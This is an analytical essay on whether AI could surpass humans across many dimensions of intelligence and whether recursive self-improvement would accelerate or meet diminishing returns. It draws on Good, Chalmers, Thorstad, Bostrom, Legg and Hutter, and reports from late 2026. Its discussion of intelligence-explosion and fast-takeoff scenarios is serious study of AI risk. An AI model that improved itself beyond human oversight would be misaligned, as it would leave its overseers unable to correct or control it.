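# Whether AI could exceed human intelligence on many dimensions at once, and whether returns to self-improvement diminish

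## The two questions and the argument that joins them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that people do by thinking, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or writing a program. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether such systems could exceed human intelligence, and if so, how far and how soon. Intelligence here means the capacity to use information to achieve goals across environments. Its dimensions are the abilities and resources it draws on that can be compared separately, such as speed, memory, or knowing how far to trust one's own judgement.

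The first question is whether AI could exceed people on many dimensions at once, or whether it will go on mixing great strengths with great weaknesses and perhaps level off near the human level. The second is whether the improvements AI systems make to AI will build on one another, so that progress speeds up, or get harder to find, so that progress slows. Writers often treat the two questions as one, largely because a short argument from 1965 depends on the answers to both.

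### Good's argument

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, expected as early as 1951 that thinking machines would overtake people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes his remark that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing had in mind computers that learn and improve. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with him, described a more specific mechanism in 1959 and gave the best-known version of it in 1965.

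Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He predicted that such a machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". His reasoning has four steps:

1. A machine far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
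3. The machine is therefore a better designer than any person, and can design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine does the same in its turn. The process repeats and accelerates, and people fall far behind.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that a machine that is a better designer than any person could design a machine better than itself. People designed the first such machine, so designing it is within human ability. A better designer can go beyond human ability, and so can design a machine more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to that successor. The argument holds only if the better designer can produce designs that people never could. If it only found the same designs sooner, it would stop where people would have stopped.

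The argument is also conditional. It describes what would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, and gives no reason to expect one by any particular date. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecast but not against the argument. Chalmers was more cautious in 2010, saying that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 somewhere above one half. He also added a proviso, absent from Good's passage, that a system able to build a better one may never do so, because a disaster intervenes, it has no inclination to, or somebody prevents it.

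Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, "recursive" because the system produced in one pass does the work of the next. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) uses the term broadly, for AI systems helping to build better AI systems, with or without people taking part. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it more strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention. The difference causes a good deal of confusion in news reports, because the broad loop is already running inside AI companies and the strict one does not exist. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase is. The word is loose, since in current practice a company uses one model to help train another.

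### Two claims that can fail separately

Good's conclusion depends on a machine being better than people in all areas and on gains not shrinking from one machine to the next, and neither claim implies the other.

Chalmers shows that an explosion could happen even if machines don't surpass humans in every ability. "Intelligence" may name a bundle of abilities with no common scale, with machines far ahead on most of them and behind on the rest. An explosion needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems with more of it. His example is programming ability. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and that programmer can build a better one, then programming ability grows rapidly whether or not anyone has a satisfactory definition of intelligence.

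If programming ability took off, other abilities would rise only to the extent that they are linked to it, and abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. If the machine lacks an ability that AI research requires, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, people have to supply it, and the self-improvement loop moves at their pace.

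If machines instead surpass people at everything but gains shrink from one generation to the next, there would be superhuman machines but no intelligence explosion. Under the opposite assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and lists three ways it might fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or greater intelligence may not make a system a much better designer.

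The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. ("Singularity" is a common name for the intelligence explosion and the break in history that would follow it.) Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level. But he thinks nobody has given strong enough evidence that gains would keep accelerating for long. One can accept everything he says and still expect machines to surpass people on every dimension.

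### What diminishing returns would do

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort yields a smaller gain than the one before. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish in the shallows are caught first, and the wait between catches grows.

To see how much depends on this, suppose a system has an ability of 100 on some agreed scale, and each generation builds the next. In one case, every generation improves on its maker by 10 per cent. In the other, the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, which is the pattern Chalmers uses to illustrate how proportionality might fail.

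| Generations | Gains of 10, 10, 10 per cent and so on | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 |

After one generation the two cases look the same, and after three the difference is modest. After 25 the steady series has grown more than tenfold, while the one with shrinking gains has levelled off a little above 121 and will never reach 122. Early progress is therefore a poor guide to which case applies.

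Diminishing returns need not produce a ceiling, however. If the gain in each generation is 10 per cent divided by the generation's number, the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5, and so on. These gains shrink too, but their sum has no limit, so ability eventually passes any given level, though it takes more than 600 generations just to double. "Diminishing returns" covers both patterns, so knowing that returns diminish settles little without knowing how quickly.

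Much of the dispute depends on the difference between the gain per unit of *effort*, which the definition uses, and the gain per *generation*, which the table shows. In a self-improvement loop the effort grows too, because a better system is also a better researcher. Suppose that each new improvement takes 10 per cent more work to find than the one before, and that each improvement lets the system do 10 per cent more work in a month. The two effects cancel, so improvements arrive at a steady rate even though each takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the system's output rises by more than the difficulty does, and slows if it rises by less. Someone who agrees with Thorstad that improvements get harder to find can therefore still expect an explosion, provided that the system's ability to find them grows faster than the difficulty. Economists have written growth equations that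 state this condition exactly.

### Slow passage, fast passage and a halt near people

"Human level" covers a wide range of ability. Chalmers counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as the average person, and as beyond human level only if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. A system between those two points could match most people at most things and still be no use in AI research, which is done by large teams of specialists. For the self-improvement loop, the relevant comparison is with those teams. A machine no better than one good researcher might still match a team, because a company can run many copies of it.

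A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine that is only somewhat better than the best people doesn't qualify, nor does one that is brilliant in only a few fields. Chalmers requires a superintelligence to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Passing the human level and reaching superintelligence are therefore separate events, and any length of time might lie between them.

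AI might surpass people slowly, either without a self-improvement loop, if human researchers keep making better systems, or with a loop in which each pass takes a long time. In the steady series above, ability grows tenfold in about 25 generations, which would take about 25 years at one generation a year. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2 per cent growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years.

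AI might also pass people quickly. If each of the same 25 generations took one month, they would take about two years in total, with returns no better than before. Larger gains at each generation would shorten the time further. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is a main target of Thorstad's, calls the takeoff "moderate" if it takes months or years and "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days. People in the AI industry also say "FOOM", as the introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) notes. Chalmers makes a much weaker claim about speed. When he writes that superintelligence would come "soon after" AI passes the human level, he allows for decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be an unreasonable guess.

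The remaining possibility, the plateau hypothesis, is that AI stops improving near human level. Chalmers mentions two forms of it. Humans might already be at a limit, either because no system could be more intelligent or because there is no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. Alternatively, more intelligent systems might be possible, but our ability to create intelligence might stop at our own level. He considers neither idea very plausible in advance, but does not rule them out.

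An argument against AI passing quickly through the human level is not an argument that it will plateau there, though people often treat it as one. Diminishing returns may flatten the curve below the human level, a little above it or enormously far above it. Anyone who predicts a plateau near the human level therefore has to explain why the curve would flatten there, which diminishing returns alone cannot do. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff has to show that progress above the human level would be rapid as well as possible, because even with plenty of room above us, AI might take a century to climb through it.

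### Where AI stands in late 2026

The AI systems of late 2026 fit none of these descriptions neatly. They are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, sometimes within a single field. Business Standard describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. A group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) came close to solving the problem, but they worked for many more hours, and people had chosen the problem for them.

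Tests tend to favour AI in comparisons with humans. Lee (2026) observes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most tests consist of tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check. In much of working life, it is unclear what needs doing, the goal shifts along the way, and colleagues disagree afterwards about whether the job went well.

Laboratories now use AI for part of their own research, so AI already helps to improve AI. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported on 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to The Indian Express, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that AI speeds up the work mostly as their assistant. It also found some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development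 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who summarised one of the conclusions as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Expert opinion on what comes next is less settled than headlines suggest. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Someone who put the chance at a few per cent might have agreed, since the statement was only that it "could" happen.

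In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gave a stronger warning. Its authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, they describe a scenario in which a year's worth of advances arrives in weeks. They also call an explosion far from certain, since shortages of computing power, parts of research that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could hold it back.

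## Whether intelligence is one quantity or many

Some writers argue, largely correctly, that intelligence has many dimensions, but their conclusion that the idea of a superhuman machine makes no sense doesn't follow. People who say that AI will become "smarter than humans" usually have a single scale in mind, with animals low on it, people higher and future machines higher still. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, there may be no such scale.

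### The case against a single scale

The best-known attack on the scale is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*. In the essay, which appears on his website The Technium, Kelly objects to how Bostrom draws intelligence as a single line running from a small animal up to a genius. He compares this line to the old picture of evolution as a ladder, which biologists gave up because every living species has an equally long history. He then asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways.

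His argument has three steps:

1. Intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, and each varies separately.
2. No common measure converts one kind into another.
3. "Smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase.

Kelly adds the engineering premise that no design can be the best on every dimension, because improving it on one makes it worse on another. A general-purpose mind would therefore do many things passably, but specialised minds would do each of them better. He expects machines to exceed people on many dimensions but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

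This prediction is hard to reconcile with step 3. It has a clear meaning and could be false. If it were, there would be a machine that did everything better than people, and most of us would call that machine smarter. Kelly concedes at the end of the essay that he could be wrong, and that someone may yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful case. They too define intelligence by how well a system achieves goals across environments, but there are a great many goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To get a single score, someone would have to divide all these tasks into types, weight each type, measure the system on each and combine the results. If one way of doing this gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always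 be another, about as reasonable, that gives a very different score, and nothing in the nature of intelligence favours one over the other.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to measuring intelligence by weighting tasks according to how much they matter to people. They argue that this standard keeps changing, since chess counted as a peak of intellect until machines mastered it. It also favours whatever humans happen to be good at. People learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic, have little working memory and quickly forget what they learn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject IQ tests as a measure, because language models already score above the human average on them, and nobody takes that as proof that the models can cope with the range of situations people cope with.

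Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", one that mixes superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns not seen in people. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such an error reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people, but doesn't prove low intelligence overall. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on one test isn't evidence of ability elsewhere.

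They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, Schneider (2024) uses the name "savant systems" for AI that is far ahead of people in some respects and clearly deficient in others. Chatbots can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet, but they also make up facts and tend to tell users what they want to hear. Schneider defines "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that behaves like a normal human across cognitive tasks. She thinks AI may never pass through that stage, because a chatbot without its present faults would still work far too fast and draw on far too much information to qualify, and no designer would limit it just to meet the definition. People who expect a humanlike machine to come before superintelligence could therefore fail to notice when superintelligence arrives.

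### The general factor in people

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated. They suggest that human abilities are weakly correlated, citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) list these as linguistic, musical, logical-mathematical, spatial, bodily, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and interpersonal (understanding others). They add that the theory caught the public's imagination but that its lasting effect on professionals was still uncertain.

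The main evidence against Gardner dates from about a century ago, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at number series and at imagining rotated shapes. One number per person can therefore predict part of that person's score on every test. Spearman called it *g*, for general intelligence, and it is now known as the general factor. Because *g* predicts only part of each score, someone with an ordinary *g* can still have an exceptional musical ear.

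Other psychologists divided intelligence more finely. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities, and J. P. Guilford's scheme had 120 categories, too many for anyone to measure separately. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult on fluid intelligence but have much less crystallised intelligence.

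The dominant model today, named after Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines these views in a three-level hierarchy. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning, memory and processing speed are below it, and dozens of narrow abilities are at the bottom. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), nearly all major IQ tests of the past three decades follow this model. Human intelligence, then, consists of many abilities that share a common component, and Gardner overstated their independence.

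The general factor gives less support to a scale that includes machines, because it describes how people differ from one another, and people all have brains of the same basic design. A person who is very quick at arithmetic is probably above average at verbal reasoning too, but a pocket calculator is quicker still and can't reason verbally at all. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most test scores fairly well, so AI systems have something like a general factor of their own. But a separate factor for each group doesn't provide a scale for comparing models with people.

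### A formula for all agents

A universal scale has to fix in advance which tasks count and how much each one counts. Legg and Hutter proposed a way to do this. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and reduced them to one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that observes and acts. They then turned the idea into a formula:

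Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, described by a rule that picks its next action from everything it has seen and done so far |
| μ | An environment, described by a rule that produces the agent's next observation and reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
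| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence, a number between 0 and 1 |

One of their examples of an environment is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, it may be better to guess none or two, and a good agent will notice and switch. Under the formula, an agent scores higher for doing well in both versions of the game and in every other environment.

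The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but choosing it would seem odd. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average when simpler environments have more weight.

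The formula ranks some agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better, since it can learn a little almost anywhere. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but they suspect that the human brain may be too specialised for handling input from the human senses to score very highly.

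No procedure can calculate K exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, only estimate it. A more serious problem is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In theoretical work the language is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and K is always relative to one such "reference machine". Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That hardly matters for many purposes, but K is an exponent in this formula, so a shift of 30 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a billion.

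Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of weights can distort scores. (Marcus Hutter co-invented the formula.) For AIXI built on any given reference machine, there is an environment in which its first action ends all reward forever and any other first action earns full reward forever. This environment is easy to compute, so the weights can be set to give it 99.9 per cent of the total. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

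Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these weights are contrived, but nobody has found a principle that picks out natural ones. One could require a reference machine that a short program can translate into some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

Other critics dispute the preference for simplicity itself. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that assigning any weights assumes that the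 environments can be compared, which someone like Kelly denies.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y correspond to two reference machines, and the most rigorous attempt at a universal scale supports their point that the weights are arbitrary.

### Learning efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can supply the skill themselves, by programming it in or by giving the system huge amounts of practice. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Chollet thinks that in such cases the machine merely carries out the programmer's solution.

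Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones. Suppose two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million. They are equally skilled, but by his definition the first is far more intelligent.

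This corrects a real weakness in ordinary tests, but it still requires choosing which tasks the system should learn efficiently. Chollet chooses tasks within the range of human experience, and he acknowledges that the resulting "generality" is limited. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would call that choice anthropocentric. It is also unclear whether learning efficiency is all we mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. A system that learned slowly, from far more practice than any person could have, might still end up better than people at achieving goals. It seems best to treat learning efficiency as an important dimension on which a machine may be ahead or behind.

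### Dominance

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly without defending any single scale of intelligence. In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he uses the example of playing centre field in baseball. The position requires running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills, and there is no obvious way to weigh one against another. Yet every major-league centre fielder is better at the position than Felten, because each of them is better than he is at every one of these skills.

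This relation is called dominance. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. We can test for dominance by checking which system is ahead on each dimension separately, without having to weigh memory against planning, for example.

Suppose intelligence has four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, and a human scores 5 on all of them.

| | Speed | Memory | Planning | Social understanding | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
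|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| System A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| System B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

System A, a savant, beats the human by 5.5 to 5 with equal weights, but loses by 3.4 to 5 under a weighting that favours planning and social understanding. It wins whenever speed and memory together carry more than three sevenths of the weight, and no fact about intelligence determines whether they should. The result also depends on the method of averaging. A geometric mean, which gives lower results for uneven scores, gives System A 4.2 with equal weights, so it loses. Kelly is therefore right about System A, and whether it is smarter than a human can't be answered without specifying what it is for.

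System B scores higher than the human under any weights. Its lowest score is 6, so its weighted average can't fall below 6, while the human's is always 5. It also scores higher on the geometric mean and when each system is judged only by its worst ability, even though its profile isn't humanlike. But System B is behind System A on speed and memory, so neither machine dominates the other, and which one ranks higher depends on the weights.

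Near-dominance supports almost as strong a conclusion. If we lower System B's planning score from 6 to 4, it no longer dominates the human. But even in the case most favourable to the human, the human comes out ahead only if planning carries more than half of the total weight. So even if the weights are arbitrary, some verdicts are more defensible than others. The more dimensions a machine leads on, and the wider its leads, the more unusual the weights must be for the human to come out ahead.

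So the many dimensions of intelligence refute the idea of a *unique ranking* of all minds, but they do not rule out a machine that exceeds people on every dimension that matters. Besides his points about dimensions and general-purpose minds, Kelly argues that emulating human thinking in silicon would cost too much, that no dimension of intelligence is infinite, and that intelligence is only one factor in progress. Felten concludes that all of Kelly's points could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since it needs only to outperform us. If machine intelligence remains a bundle of abilities, Felten expects machines to pass us on more and more dimensions over a long period, with no single moment of overtaking.

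One reader replied to Felten that we know the component skills of a centre fielder but have no comparable list for intelligence. That objection is fair, and a result from Leike and Hutter strengthens it. They prove that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, one can define an environment that rewards what the worse one does and punishes what the other does. By that standard, no person is more intelligent than an earthworm, which is surely not what anybody means by the word. Dominance makes sense only relative to a restricted list of dimensions, which someone has to choose.

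Lengthening the list does less harm than changing the weights. If System B is ahead of the human on four dimensions and we add a fifth on which the human is ahead, System B no longer dominates the human, but the human doesn't dominate System B either. Adding dimensions can remove a ranking but can't reverse it, whereas changing the weights can. Swapping dimensions can also reverse a ranking. System A dominates the human if the list holds only speed and memory, but the human dominates System A if the list holds only planning and social understanding, so a long list is safer than a short one.

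### Comparing machines with people on a list

A group at Google DeepMind that includes Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author from 2007, has proposed such a list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The group proposes giving AI systems and a large sample of adults the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

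A system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would come close to dominating almost everyone in the sample. Hardly anyone is that good at all ten, so this would be more impressive than "better than 99 per cent of people" sounds. But in a sample of 1,000 people, about ten would still be ahead of it on each faculty, and they might be a different ten each time. To meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the system would have to surpass all of them.

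Weights are also needed within each faculty, because a score for "reasoning" is an average over many reasoning tasks. A system could therefore outscore a person on reasoning overall but do worse on a quarter of the tasks. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to calculate these scores, and that good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are largely missing. They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately.

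*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that claims of "human-level" performance depend on the benchmark and also on who took it, often a small group that happened to be available. It proposes placing every ability on a scale tied to the whole range of human performance. Dominating the average adult, any one expert, or the best expert in every field would be three very different achievements, and readers can seldom tell from a headline which one is meant.

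### Whether some human strengths will remain

Chilson and Schwitzgebel not only reject a unique ranking but also expect that people will probably continue to outperform machines in some ways as long as AI is built differently from us. They also think AI is unlikely to reproduce every human capacity. Schneider is more tentative, suggesting that AI may never surpass us in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, but also that a future system combining several methods might surpass us at everything.

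The claim that people will always be better than AI at something is certainly true if any environment counts, because Leike and Hutter's proof implies that some environment will always favour people. The same proof applies to earthworms, so the claim is interesting only if people's remaining strengths are ones they care about, which would need evidence.

A difference in design gives us reason to expect a profile with a different shape from ours, but it is little evidence of how high the lowest point will be. System B's profile has a very different shape from the human's, yet System B is no weaker on any dimension.

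Kelly's premise about trade-offs doesn't support his argument, because trade-offs constrain designs that have the same resources. A professional centre fielder may have given up some power for speed and still beat Felten at both. Kelly's analogy with industrial machinery, in which no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, carries over poorly to software. A crane can't easily carry a lathe and a sewing machine, but a language model can call a calculator, a chess program and a database when a task requires them. The whole system would have to dominate, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing it with its built-in tools. Combining tools also adds difficulties, since the system must choose the right tool and detect when it fails, but nobody has shown that these difficulties must leave people ahead.

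Present systems give the claim some support. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Language, semantic memory (general knowledge) and social cognition are among the strongest. Action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when out of sight) are among the weakest. The order is much the same across systems, which suggests that it comes from how developers build AI rather than from a quirk of one model.

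The same results can also be read the other way. The systems differ in overall level but share roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so if the level keeps rising, even their weakest abilities may eventually pass the human level. The ranking compares a system's abilities with one another, not with people's, so a system's weakest ability may already be above some people's and its strongest below others'. Social cognition, which is close to one of the areas where Schneider thought people might stay ahead, ranks near the top.

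I think the claim is plausible for the systems of the next few years and poorly supported as a permanent forecast.

The pace of self-improvement also depends on which strengths humans keep. If AI improves itself through software research, a lasting human lead in research judgement could slow it, but a lead in manual dexterity would have little effect.

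## Speed and scale

A mind can get more done without thinking any better if it gains speed or scale. Speed means taking more thinking steps per second. Scale means having more of the same thing, such as extra copies, a larger memory or a bigger store of shared knowledge. Better thinking means reaching ideas that the mind would otherwise have missed, however long it worked. Machines' most obvious advantages over people are speed and scale, so an important question is how far these can make up for thinking that is no better than ours.

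### Three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes.

A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it becomes more capable when more minds join or when they organise themselves better. A *quality* superintelligence may be no faster than a person, but it does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people do things that other animals cannot.

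A collective is good at work that splits into parts, while a fast mind has the advantage when every step depends on the one before. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually create the other two. A mind a thousand times faster than a person's could spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better mind while only one year passed outside. The extra time would help only if a mind of human quality could find such a design.

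### The advantages of digital minds

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, made an inventory of what a mind might gain from running on a computer. He included both AI systems and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds in software form. These are the advantages on his list that concern speed and scale:

| Advantage | What it would allow | What it depends on |
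|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | More thoughts, one after another, in the same time | Faster hardware |
| Parallel power and memory | More trains of thought at once, and more considerations in each decision | More hardware |
| Copying | A fully trained worker as soon as the files are in place | Enough hardware to run each copy |
| Co-operation | Large groups whose members have no private interests | Goals that stay the same in every copy |
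| Communication | Faster exchange of information, with fewer misunderstandings | Minds with similar concepts |
| Sharing skills | One mind learns something and all the others then have it | Skills that separate cleanly from the rest of the mind |

A mind that works 10 per cent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of work every year. Being able to copy an AI makes a bigger difference, since a person needs two or three decades of growth and education before doing most kinds of skilled work. *Human-level is not the limit*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, adds that the computers a company uses to train a model can afterwards run many copies of it. A large AI workforce could therefore appear as soon as the first system is trained.

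Sotala also lists self-editing and freedom from human biases, which have more to do with introspection and rationality. He considers it an open question how large all these advantages are, because many require minds that are easy to understand and modify. Today's language models only partly meet his conditions. A company can copy one exactly, but its skills can't be cleanly separated into modules. When one copy works something out, the others get the result by reading text or through further training.

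### Chip speed and thinking speed

The usual argument for an enormous advantage in speed compares neurons with computer chips. A Medley of Potpourri (2021) quotes Bostrom's figures:

| | Brain | Computer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rate | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | A processor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second | 10 million |
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres a second | The speed of light, about 300 million metres a second | 2.5 million |

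*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a chip's clock speed doesn't imply that an AI thinks millions of times faster than a person. Each tick of the clock completes only a tiny part of any useful calculation, and the chip spends many ticks waiting for data to arrive from memory.

The essay applies this to a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model runs its text through about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications of large tables of numbers. Each multiplication needs the result of the previous one. On the A100, a chip that many AI companies used at the time, a multiplication that uses the hardware efficiently takes about 100 millionths of a second. The 200 multiplications for one token therefore take about 20 thousandths of a second, or about 28 million ticks of the chip's clock, so the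 model can write about 50 tokens a second.

The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using a great many at once. The essay puts its capacity at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of one H100 GPU. It concludes that current models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, though they are much better at doing many things in parallel.

For the speed at which models produce words, that conclusion is too strong, as some simple arithmetic shows. Take a model that writes 100 tokens a second, with an average of 0.75 words to a token:

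- 100 tokens a second is 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute.
- A person speaks about 150 words a minute.
- The model produces words 30 times as fast.

A thirtyfold advantage is large, but far short of ten-millionfold. It also measures only output, and a person may do a lot of thinking between two words, while a model may need thousands of tokens to work out something a person sees at a glance.

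Hardware has improved since the essay's estimate. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) describes a programming model that writes more than 1,000 tokens a second on specialised chips, about 300 times the speed of speech by the same arithmetic. But part of the gain came from making the model smaller, which reduced its accuracy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model*, Codex-Spark scores 58.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a programming test on which the larger GPT-5.3-Codex scores 77.3 per cent.

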